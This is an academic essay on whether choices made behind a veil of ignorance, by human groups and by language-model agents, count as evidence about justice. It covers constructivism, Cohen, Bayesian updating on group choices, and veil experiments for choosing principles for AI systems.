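Sharon Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, defends a kind of constructivism that does not rely on an ideal procedure. She replaces the usual procedural description of constructivism with one based on a "practical standpoint", the point of view of someone who already values things.

*Applications in Metaethics*, a 2013 handout for a Harvard philosophy course, explains how this differs from views like Rawls's, which it calls "restricted" because they explain why some moral judgments are correct by taking others for granted. Rawls, for instance, assumes that citizens are free and equal and constructs principles of justice from that assumption. Street's "thoroughgoing" constructivism takes no value for granted. On Street's view, someone has a reason to do something if the judgment that they have this reason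 survives scrutiny from the standpoint of all their other judgments about reasons.

Suppose a woman is convinced that she must get to Rome immediately. If flying is the only way to get there in time, she has a reason by her own standards to board a plane, even if she hasn't yet realized that no train is fast enough. A person's judgments can also conflict. Another woman is determined both to eat a bowl of chili and to live a long life, but doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she has a fatal allergy. Street settles the conflict in favour of the judgment the woman holds more deeply, which depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to everything else she values.

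Street's view allows two people to have different reasons without either being mistaken, but this doesn't support the constitutive claim, because the difference comes from what each of them values and not from which experiment they joined. A taxpayer has a reason to support a floor if and only if her deepest values commit her to it, even if every group makes the same choice.

The handout's main criticism of Street widens the gap. Even if people's judgments give them reasons, those judgments need not give anyone else reasons. Suppose Ana judges that Ben must get to Rome, and flying is the only way. By Ana's standards Ben has a reason to fly, but he may have no reason to go to Rome at all. Five students who decide what a stranger should pay in tax are in Ana's position.

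### Cohen's argument from facts to principles

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that principles that depend on facts always rest on deeper principles that don't depend on facts. He used "principle" to mean a general directive about what people ought or ought not to do. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009) quotes his definition of a fact as any truth, other than a principle, that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. The finding that 63 of 81 groups chose a floor is a fact in this sense.

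Ronzoni and Valentini, in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, discuss Cohen's example of someone who believes that people should keep their promises, because only then can others safely pursue their projects. Asked why that matters, she says that we ought to help people pursue their projects. This deeper principle would still hold if projects did not depend on promises. If it rests on a further fact, such as that people need projects to be happy, an even deeper principle about happiness has to explain why that fact matters. Cohen thinks the chain must end, because someone who could never finish it would not know why she holds her principles. It cannot end with a fact, because a fact supports a principle only if something explains why it does.

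The same questions apply to an experimenter:

1. She says that society should guarantee everyone $10,000 because groups behind a veil chose that floor.
2. Asked why their choice matters, she says that we ought to follow whatever principles people would agree to if they could not favour themselves.
3. Asked why we ought to do that, she says that nobody's interests count for more than anyone else's.

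Her last two answers would be just as good if the groups had chosen the average principle, so no experiment of this kind could have established them.

Cohen's argument rules out choices as the ultimate source of justice, but it does not quite refute the constitutive claim. Ben should have the cherry because he won the toss. This rests on a deeper principle, that a fair lottery is a good way to assign something nobody has a special claim to, but the toss still makes the cherry his. In the same way, a group's choice might make a principle just if some deeper principle gave it that power. The experimenter must defend that deeper principle by ordinary moral reasoning, and she will find it much easier to defend "follow what impartial people would agree to" than "follow what these five students agreed to".

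Ronzoni and Valentini think constructivists can accept Cohen's chain but end it with a rule about how to theorize rather than a moral principle. The rule is not to start from assumptions that go beyond what we can plausibly claim to know. Since nobody has compelling proof for or against independent moral facts, people should look for principles they can justify to one another. Cohen objected that the original position already assumes a moral principle, that people are free and equal. Ronzoni and Valentini answer that equality is part of justifying something to other people. They imagine people who disagree deeply about how to live together, one of whom proposes doing whatever Rex says. The others have no reason to agree unless Rex knows better than they do.

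This is a reasonable defence of constructivism, though Ronzoni and Valentini admit that several procedures would fit their rule and could give different answers. The defence doesn't help an experimenter who wants the choice itself to have authority, because her participants are in Rex's position. If they are better placed than the rest of us to see what is just, their choice is evidence. Otherwise we have no more reason to do what they say than what Rex says.

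Cohen's second objection also challenges the claim that the choices are evidence. He distinguishes fundamental principles of justice from "rules of regulation", which people adopt for their effects. A rule of regulation may take account of incentives, stability and how easily people can check whether others obey it, but Cohen thinks none of these affects what justice is. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's participants chose lower floors partly because they worried that a high floor would discourage work. On Cohen's view, they were choosing a rule of regulation, so their choice is poor evidence about justice itself.

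The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Rawls and Cohen may be using the word "justice" for different things. Rawls wanted principles to govern how people deal with one another, and said that a conception of justice should also help with efficiency, coordination and stability. Participants who worry about incentives are answering his question, or one close to it. An experimenter must therefore decide which question she is asking before she can say what a choice is evidence for.

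### A veil that works

Choices made behind a veil are evidence for a principle only if there is some reason to expect people behind a veil to choose well. Paulo and Pölzler (2020) state this condition most clearly in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*. They argue that when most participants favour a judgment behind a veil, their agreement is evidence for it, provided that the veil is effective and robust. If the judgment lacks majority support, they argue, there is less reason to accept it. A veil is effective if it makes people more impartial, and robust if irrelevant details, such as the order of the questions, do not easily change their answers.

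Experimenters can test both conditions. To test effectiveness, Paulo and Pölzler suggest comparing people who choose behind a veil with people who choose without one. If rich participants without a veil favour low taxes and poor ones favour high taxes, and this difference is smaller behind the veil, the veil has probably made participants more impartial. If participants give much the same answers with and without a veil, it has probably had no effect, because people's ordinary judgments are usually somewhat partial.

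By this test, only some veils work. In the ventilator study by Huang and colleagues, imagining an equal chance of being either patient narrowed the gap between older and younger participants' choices. In Marcon and colleagues' experiment, two minutes of thinking behind a veil did not make students fairer. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had no group whose members knew their income classes when they chose a principle, so their results cannot show how much the veil contributed.

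The test can give false positives, however. A persuasive leaflet about saving the young might also have narrowed the gap between old and young without making anyone impartial. Participants who found the veil so confusing that they answered at random would show no link between income and choice. Paulo and Pölzler allow for this by requiring that there be no plausible alternative explanation, but ruling out the alternatives takes most of the effort in applying the test.

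Paulo and Pölzler knew of no research on whether veils are robust. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's variants come fairly close to such research, and the floor constraint remained the most common choice however they framed the task. Nobody seems to have tried Paulo and Pölzler's suggestion to vary whether people set aside their age or their gender first.

The evidence is most direct when a philosopher's argument relies on a simple veil that experimenters can reproduce. Peter Singer and others defended allocating health care by quality-adjusted life years, which count a year of life for less if the patient's health is poor. They argued that self-interested people would choose this method if they knew the details of two patients but not which patient they were. Experimenters can present almost exactly that choice, but Rawls's parties are much harder to imitate.

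Even a veil that passes both tests only makes people impartial, and impartial people can be wrong. If everyone in a group overestimates how much an income floor would discourage work, they may set it too low without favouring anybody.

### The objection that the veil only illustrates

Some philosophers think Rawls never intended the veil as evidence. He called the original position a "device of representation", so perhaps it only makes his abstract arguments easier to grasp. In that case, students' choices behind a veil have no bearing on his principles.

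Paulo and Pölzler reply that the original position must be more than an illustration, because Rawls uses it in reflective equilibrium to help justify the principles. They add that, even as an illustration, the veil would be a bad way to explain his reasoning if people who imagined it kept choosing something other than his principles.

Pölzler and Paulo (2021), in *Thought experiments and experimental ethics*, describe how researchers could test whether a thought experiment illustrates an argument well. The researchers would give the thought experiment to some people and the abstract argument to others, then see whether both groups reach the same view. Participants wouldn't need to choose for real money, because the test concerns only how well people understand the argument.

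Paulo and Pölzler are right that the original position justifies principles as well as illustrating them. But the justification comes from its conditions and the reasoning from them, and a student can misunderstand either. If pupils keep misreading a diagram in a geometry proof, their teacher should draw a better one, but she need not doubt the theorem. She should begin to doubt it only if pupils who clearly understand the diagram find a step in the proof that does not follow.

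### What ten groups are worth

How much should a choice change someone's mind? The following numbers are invented. Suppose a group picks the floor-constraint principle with probability 0.7 if the principle is just and 0.4 if it is not. The rule for updating on evidence is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the choice if the principle is just ÷ probability of the choice if it is not).

One group's choice therefore multiplies the odds that the principle is just by 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75. A woman who is initially 20 percent sure the principle is just (odds of 1 to 4) should become about 30 percent sure. If ten independent groups all choose it, their choices multiply her initial odds by 1.75¹⁰, or about 269, and she should be almost 99 percent sure.

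A group that chooses something else multiplies the odds by 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. If seven of ten groups choose the floor, the odds are multiplied by 1.75⁷ × 0.5³, or about 6.3. The same calculation for Frohlich and Oppenheimer's 63 out of 81 groups gives almost eight billion. Students dividing a few dollars shouldn't make anyone that certain about justice, so something in the calculation must be wrong.

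The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the groups are independent, meaning that once we know whether the principle is just, learning what one group chose does not help us predict what another will choose. Suppose instead that a single shared influence settles the choice for all ten groups. The probability that all ten choose the floor is then 0.7 if it is just and 0.4 if it is not, so ten choices of the floor multiply the odds that it is just by 1.75, the same as one choice does.

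Even a small chance of a shared bias makes a big difference. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that something about the experiment makes every group choose the floor, whether or not that principle is just, and that otherwise the groups choose independently, as before. The table shows how much each result multiplies the odds.

| Result (invented numbers) | No shared bias | 10% chance of shared bias |
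|---|---|---|
| One group, which chooses the floor | 1.75 | 1.59 |
| Seven of ten groups choose the floor | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| All ten groups choose the floor | 269 | 1.25 |

If we allow for a possible bias, the ratio for ten out of ten is (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7¹⁰) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰), or about 1.25. This makes complete agreement weaker evidence than a single group's choice, and much weaker than seven out of ten. Without a shared bias, ten groups that each pick a just principle 70 percent of the time would all pick it only about 3 percent of the time, so when all ten do, a shared bias is the more likely explanation. Seven out of ten is stronger evidence because the three dissenting groups rule out this bias, which would have affected them too.

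There are plenty of reasons to suspect that a shared influence affected the choices in real experiments. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups were all made up of university students choosing from the same four principles, and most had worked through the same practice tables, in which helping the poorest was usually expensive. Repeating the experiment in another country with a translation of the same booklet does not remove these influences. The groups' income floors were also not independent. Warsaw groups set theirs much higher than North American groups did, so learning one Polish group's floor would help to predict another's.

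Replacing students with philosophers would not solve the problem. Critics of these experiments sometimes say that only experts' judgments count. Paulo and Pölzler reply that philosophers are also prone to order and framing effects, and that researchers could test philosophers too. But many philosophers first read about the veil and the difference principle in the same book, so their agreement with Rawls would hardly be independent of him.

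A few groups that differ in whatever might be misleading the others would give much stronger evidence for a principle than more groups of the same kind. Researchers could recruit pensioners and factory workers, offer a longer list of principles, or use income tables in which a high minimum income lowers the average only slightly.

Finding realistic values to replace 0.7 and 0.4 would be harder still. An experimenter would have to test her groups on principles already known to be just or unjust, such as religious toleration or slavery. The groups would probably do well, but this would not show that they can judge how much income inequality is fair. To test that, she would need known answers to similarly hard questions, and if she had enough of those, she would have little need for the experiment.

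### Popular opinion and public justification

The political theorist Adam Swift has argued that popular opinion cannot settle what is just. A survey can establish what people believe about justice, but not whether they are right. In many countries most people once thought that women should not vote, and they were wrong. Putting people behind a veil may remove some of their prejudices, but their answers are still opinions. Pölzler and Paulo similarly accept that pushing the man off the footbridge could be morally required even if most people refused to do it.

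Allard and Cova make a case for empirical data that mostly avoids this objection. They point out that philosophers often rely on premises they expect readers to find obvious, and researchers can check whether readers do. For example, some philosophers hold that only human actions and their consequences can be unjust. Allard and Cova asked people about an illness that kills one in a hundred young adults. 66 percent still chose a description that called the situation unfair when the illness was genetic and had no cure, compared with 95 percent when a cure existed but society had decided it was too expensive.

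This is good evidence about what people mean by "unfair", since ordinary speakers are competent to use the word. It undermines an argument that restricts the state's duties by appealing to the ordinary meaning of "injustice". It does not show that a genetic illness is unjust, because people can understand a word and still apply it wrongly.

Allard and Cova also argue that if the purpose of political philosophy is to help people who disagree live together, even a true theory will be useless unless it starts from premises that ordinary citizens can accept. They quote the political philosopher David Miller, who holds that a theory of justice should be "publicly justifiable". Miller thinks that people give most weight to need among those bound by solidarity, to desert among those who work together for their own ends, and to equality among citizens.

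Surveys support the idea that people hold several principles at once. In one survey of 30,000 people in 24 European countries, 90 percent said that a just society must meet everyone's basic needs, 81 percent that it must recognize merit, and 65 percent that it must eliminate large inequalities of income. In a survey about wages in 41 countries, however, more people endorsed criteria based on desert than on need. Allard and Cova think the results probably differ because the surveys asked different questions. Survey answers, like choices made behind a veil, are useful evidence only if they do not change too easily with the wording.

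Miller's reply to the objection works if popular opinion limits which theories a society can use but doesn't decide which of them is true. Citizens who have to obey a principle should be able to see some reason for it. But a principle is publicly justifiable if people could come to accept it for good reasons, even if they don't accept it now. Most people in 1800 did not accept that women should vote, though someone could have given them excellent reasons. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's sessions measured something a little closer to justifiability than a survey does, because participants had to give reasons to one another. Still, a 25-minute discussion among students is a limited test of what a whole public could accept.

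### Whether people would choose the veil

If principles must be acceptable to the people who live under them, perhaps the procedure for choosing those principles must be acceptable to them too. Someone who thinks the veil is an absurd way to decide about justice has little reason to care what anyone chooses behind it. Most experimenters had assumed a procedure and recorded the results. Bruner and Lindauer instead asked participants how attractive they found different descriptions of the original position.

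Participants had no marked preference between the veil and the impartial spectator, which fits the evidence that no single choice situation can fill the role contract theorists have in mind for it. An experimenter therefore can't answer a sceptic by saying that everyone already accepts the veil as the fair way to decide.

Some contract theorists had expected people's favourite procedures to match their favourite principles, so that egalitarians, for example, would tend to endorse the veil. Bruner and Lindauer found no robust relationship between the two. This is encouraging in that it suggests people do not judge a procedure mainly by whether it will produce the result they want. But it also means that someone can sincerely favour a principle and reject the procedure that leads to it, or accept the procedure and dislike its result. Such a person has to decide which to give up, and counting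 other people's preferences will not settle that question.

Even if a large majority had preferred the veil, that would not show that it makes people impartial, because Bruner and Lindauer measured only how appropriate people find a procedure. Basing the veil's authority on the majority's preference would also raise the same problem again. People might prefer whichever procedure they expect to suit them, so someone would have to ask under what conditions they should choose it. If they should choose it behind a veil, the argument assumes that the veil is fair before anyone has chosen it.

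## Experiments that choose principles for AI systems

Companies that build AI systems have to decide which principles those systems will follow, and the people affected disagree about morality. In 2020 Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argued that developers should look for principles that people with different values could accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into a machine. In his view, even someone who found the true theory could not count on convincing everyone else, so she would end up imposing her values on people who reject them. One way to find fair principles, he suggested, was to ask which ones people would choose for AI behind a veil of ignorance.

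Gabriel's veil hid as much as Rawls's, including the choosers' moral beliefs. He guessed that the choosers would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thought they might want people to keep some control over AI, and might insist that it bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off people in the world. He also thought democratic votes could make principles binding in a way that a good justification alone cannot.

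### The harvesting game

Weidinger, McKee, Gabriel and colleagues had real people make a choice of this kind in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023). They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a short test on the instructions.

Each participant joined a group of four and harvested trees in her own field, for a bonus that rose with her harvest. Some fields had many trees and others had few. Each participant also chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help the group. The assistant could collect trees for "the players who are most disadvantaged", or it could "collect as many trees as possible". Under the maximizing principle, the assistant worked mainly in the fields with many trees, where it could harvest more, so it helped participants who were already lucky.

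About half of the participants chose before they learned which field was theirs, while the rest, the control group, already knew. The table shows how much the veil changed participants' choices and whether they stood by them afterwards.

| Study | People analysed | What was different | Effect on choosing to help the worst-off (odds ratio) | Effect on standing by the choice (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
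| 1 | 209 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) | 8.6 (2.3 to 34.0) |
| 2 | 776 | Larger sample | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) | 3.8 (1.9 to 7.7) |
| 3 | 707 | Real-time video game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) | 3.3 (1.1 to 10.5) |
| 4 | 213 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) | Not significant |
| 5 | 196 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | Not significant | Not significant |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the veil made no difference. If half of a control group chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72 percent did so behind the veil. The ranges in brackets show how uncertain each estimate is. Studies 2 and 3 are the best guides because they were much larger, and they suggest a moderate effect.

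The control group improves on Frohlich and Oppenheimer's design, which had none. In the first four studies, hiding people's positions changed what they chose.

### What the labels did

In study 5, participants saw bar charts of what each player would get under each principle, but no description in words. The veil had no significant effect on their choices (p = .21). Gabriel and McKee (2023) wrote in *How can we build human values into AI?* that the pattern appeared in all five variations of the game, but the published result for study 5 doesn't support that.

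Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a principle described in words before they can reason about it morally. That may be true, but "disadvantaged" is also a sympathetic word, and participants who read it can easily tell which answer sounds kinder. The bar charts already showed them who would get what, and one of Rawls's parties would compare those shares and ignore the principles' names.

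The result might also be due to chance. With only 196 people, study 5 could easily have missed an effect as small as those in studies 2 and 3. But if the wording does matter, whoever writes the descriptions can influence the choice. That would often be the developer, and the procedure was meant to stop developers from imposing their own values.

### Fairness or insurance

Weidinger and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices. Raters who did not know each participant's group marked explanations that mentioned fairness or equality. Among veiled participants in study 1, mentioning fairness accounted for 51.2 percent of the variation in choices by one statistical measure, compared with 6.5 percent for attitudes to risk and 2.5 percent or less for political orientation. The researchers conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness.

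This comparison is biased towards fairness as the explanation. Participants explained the choice being studied after they had made it, and someone who has just told an assistant to help the disadvantaged will probably call that fair, whatever her motive. The risk questionnaire measured general attitudes, which are bound to be a weaker guide to one decision in a game about trees. One participant, not knowing which field would be his or hers, wrote "I might as well make it more fair for everyone". The words "might as well" suggest someone who was happy to be fair when it required no obvious sacrifice.

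Study 4 is a better test because participants knew that the other players were bots. Helping the worst-off player could benefit no other person, yet veiled participants still chose to do so more often than the control group. Concern for others does not explain this well, but insurance against being the worst-off player does, just as it explained most of the change in Hörisch's experiment. Even so, mentions of fairness accounted for 29.8 percent of the variation in study 4, and risk attitudes for only 8.9 percent. People evidently talk about fairness even towards players who cannot be treated unfairly, so their explanations do not reliably show their motives.

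In study 5, the veil also made participants more likely to mention fairness but did not significantly change what they chose. Thinking about fairness may therefore not be enough to make people favour the worst-off.

### Standing by the choice

After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle she would choose for another round. They were most interested in people whose first choice had helped them but would not help them in the new field. In study 2, the proportions of these people who repeated their choice were:

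| First choice | Veil | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Maximize the total | 29% | 33% |

Participants behind the veil were more than twice as likely as the others to stick with the principle of helping the worst-off when it was against their interest. The veil made no such difference for the maximizing principle, which most people in both groups abandoned.

People who choose behind a veil to help the worst-off could keep that choice more often than a control group even if the veil changed nobody's commitments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 people in every 100 always choose to help the worst-off because they think it fair, and the other 60 choose whatever suits them. In the control group, everyone with a poor field chooses to help the worst-off, but only 40 percent keep that choice when they move to a good field. Behind the veil, the same 40 people choose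 to help the worst-off, and perhaps 20 of the others do so as insurance against getting a poor field. When these 60 people move to a good field, 40 of them, or 67 percent, keep their choice.

In this example, the veil changes only who initially chooses the principle. The example also predicts no difference between the groups for the maximizing principle, because only self-interested people choose it in either group. Weidinger and colleagues found that veiled participants who mentioned fairness were more likely to repeat their choice. That finding fits this explanation as well as theirs.

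The second round was also imaginary, so nobody lost money by repeating a choice. Participants had just explained their first choice in writing, and someone who has called a principle fair may not want to drop it a minute later. In Faillo and colleagues' experiment, keeping to an agreed rule cost €2.50, and only about half of the participants did so.

### Are endorsed preferences more authoritative?

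Weidinger and colleagues accept that evidence like theirs "cannot conclusively settle" how to choose principles for AI, because that is a question about what people ought to do, but they think such evidence can inform the answer. They also argue that stable preferences are useful because developers would not need to keep changing a system to match them. They add that we may judge preferences people endorse on reflection to be "more authoritative" than others.

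This is plausible if it means that endorsed preferences are a better guide to what a particular person wants. Suppose a man decides in January to give a tenth of his income to charity, and still wants to when the payment is due in December. An assistant who manages his money has good reason to make the payment. But his decision gives his neighbour no reason to donate a tenth of her income. In the harvesting game, one person's choice settled how the assistant would treat all four players. If the other three had been people, her sticking to that choice would have shown them how much she meant it, but they could still have asked why her principle should govern them.

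The test is also a poor measure of reflection. A participant who changed her mind because she thought of a good objection would be closer to Rawls's reflective equilibrium, but the researchers would count her as failing to endorse her choice.

The fact that people abandoned the maximizing principle should not weaken its authority much either. They abandoned it after learning that it would leave them worse off, which is a consideration the veil exists to exclude. Repeating a choice against one's own interest is more impressive because self-interest cannot explain it. The 66 percent therefore matter, though mainly as evidence that many participants sincerely thought the assistant should help the worst-off.

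### One chooser and two principles

Each participant in these studies chose a principle without reaching any agreement with the others. She believed that the researchers had picked her from the group to decide for everyone, and that the others would never find out. The other three players were bots, although only participants in study 4 knew this. Unlike Rawls's parties, the participants did not reason alike, since some chose the maximizing principle behind the same veil, and the design had no way to settle their disagreement.

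This is a serious gap because Gabriel's original problem was disagreement about values. The experiment hid which field a participant had but left her moral and religious beliefs in place, so it could reduce only the disagreements that came from self-interest. Weidinger and colleagues can reply that political views made little difference to the choice. That is encouraging, but all the participants in study 1 lived in the United Kingdom, and dividing imaginary trees does not involve many of the things people disagree about most deeply.

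The short list of options matters too. The harvesting game had no option like the floor constraint that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose, so someone who wanted a guaranteed minimum had to pick whichever principle seemed closer. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such mixed principles, as well as tasks in health care and education and cases where one of the players owns the AI. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI*, one of the researchers reasonably called the work a "proof of concept" for gathering people's considered views.

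Some philosophers apply Rawls's principles to AI without asking anyone to choose again. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that algorithms that help decide who gets parole, credit or welfare are now part of society's basic institutions, so Rawls's principles already apply to them. Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, also takes these principles as given and derives guidelines for developers from them. The highest-priority guideline is that an AI system must not threaten anyone's basic liberties, which would make mass surveillance wrong even if it benefited the worst-off.

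No participant in the harvesting game could have chosen that guideline, because the game didn't involve liberties. Westerstrand's approach covers more of what matters about AI, but it depends entirely on whether Rawls's argument is sound. It gives someone who rejects Rawls's principles no new reason to accept them.

### Simulating an agreement

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), again including Gabriel, propose that an AI system try to work out for itself what the people affected would agree to. Their ideal is the agreement that rational people would reach with full information and unlimited time. A system can rarely calculate that, so it would choose among less demanding methods, such as following a rule that people settled earlier or simulating a negotiation. They also mention a simulated veil of ignorance. When the decision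 is important enough, the system might consult actual people.

In one version of the proposal, the system picks the method with the highest expected value of

(Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*ₙ) − *C*,

where each Δ*u* is what one person gains compared with having no agreement, and *C* is the cost of using the method.

This ideal is quite different from Rawls's because it measures each person's gain against what they would have without an agreement. Suppose Ana and Ben can share 12 hours of an assistant's time, and an hour is worth the same to each. If neither would get any time without a deal, the product of their gains is highest when they take six hours each. If Ana would get four hours without a deal and Ben none, and she receives *x* hours under the deal, the product is (*x* − 4)(12 − *x*), which is highest when she takes eight hours and Ben takes four. Someone who did not know whether she was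 Ana or Ben would have no reason to give Ana more. A system that switched between a simulated negotiation and a simulated veil to save computing time could therefore change which division it selects as fair.

Other designers borrow only a small part of Rawls's idea. *AgentCity* (2026), a plan for governing large numbers of AI agents, compares its registration rules to the veil because they apply equally to every agent. But nobody chooses the rules in ignorance of their own position, and a rule can apply equally to everyone while suiting some much better than others.

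### Groups of AI agents behind a veil

Deck and colleagues' replication of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment replaced the human participants with agents that ran on large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of human writing. Most groups of agents chose a floor constraint.

Deck and colleagues told each agent to behave like a college student and took the agents through most of the original procedure. The agents spoke in turn, usually for at most ten rounds, and had limited memory. Before each round, they received a private prompt to think about their strategy. Unlike the human participants, they took no comprehension test and could not propose principles of their own. Their pay was added to an imaginary bank balance.

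The researchers then varied the models and the language:

| Groups' choice | Chinese models | US models | English | Mandarin | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor constraint | 15 | 21 | 30 | 27 | 17 |
| Difference principle | 14 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Range constraint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| No agreement | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 15 |

Groups of agents run on Chinese models chose the difference principle 14 times out of 33. Only one of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's 81 human groups did. Changing the agents' language from English to Spanish raised the number of groups that failed to agree from 4 to 15 out of 34, although the principles and incomes were the same.

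These results make it hard to treat the main finding as a discovery about justice. A company that wanted its system to follow the difference principle could pick a model more likely to choose it, then claim that the agents had chosen impartially. Deck and colleagues call such selective adjustment "translation hacking" and ask researchers to document every design choice. They add that results may change whenever developers update the models.

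The number of groups also overstates the evidence, because groups that run on the same model share what it learned in training and their choices are therefore far from independent. The training text probably includes a good deal about Rawls and perhaps Frohlich and Oppenheimer's results. An agent that argues for a floor may be repeating what the model learned about earlier participants.

### The standing of simulated choosers

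An agreement among these agents binds nobody, because they gave up nothing by making it and no person had authorized them to make it. Their choices could matter only as evidence, whose value depends on what a researcher wants to learn.

A researcher who uses AI agents to learn what people would choose needs to show that the agents choose as people do. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with people on problems of dividing goods and found significant differences for every model tested. GPT-4o came closest to the human answers. The models often preferred a division in which nobody would rather have someone else's share, even when another division would have done more for the worst-off person. Deck and colleagues likewise warn against treating agents as equivalent to human participants. Even if the agents matched people perfectly, they would only reproduce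 the human choices, and the doubts about what those choices show would remain.

A researcher might instead hope that a language model would come closer to Rawls's chooser than any human participant can. Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that a model has no class, race or childhood to forget, and has learned from the writing of people in many different positions.

A language model has no social position of its own, so it avoids a problem that experimenters cannot solve with people, who already know their positions. But Rawls's parties do have positions, even though they do not know what they are. They care about the worst outcome because they must protect interests that they know are at stake. A model with no interests at stake is more like an outside observer. It may still be partial, since, as Neuman says, educated and well-connected people produce more of the text that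 models learn from. Deck and colleagues' agents did not even have the advantage of lacking an identity, because their instructions gave them one.

Neuman proposes ways to test whether a model reasons impartially. Researchers could ask for its judgment with no assigned identity, then after telling it that it is rich or poor, and then after telling it that it does not know which. They could also give it facts about invented groups, such as the "Orins" and "Belans", and see whether its answer changes when familiar racial or religious labels replace those names. A model that passed would be more useful for checking arguments about justice. For example, it could find a step that Rawls overlooked, which anyone could then examine regardless of who found it.

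Neuman denies that a model's recommendation can make a distribution legitimate. People have a political standing that simulated people lack, so a government that must consult a community cannot do so by asking a model what the community would say.

Some recent proposals for choosing AI principles involve the people affected. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), Gabriel and Keeling argued in 2025 that principles should come from procedures that include those with a stake in the result. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method for turning the reasons people give for their views into an AI "constitution", a list of principles for a model to follow. The method scores possible principles automatically, but the paper says developers should not mistake a high score for public support and should check the finished constitution with the people it is meant to represent.

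Participants preferred constitutions written by this method to those written by a rival method when they compared whole constitutions, but had little preference when they judged the principles one at a time. In veil experiments, people choose a single principle, so their choices might not show what they would think of that principle as part of a larger set.
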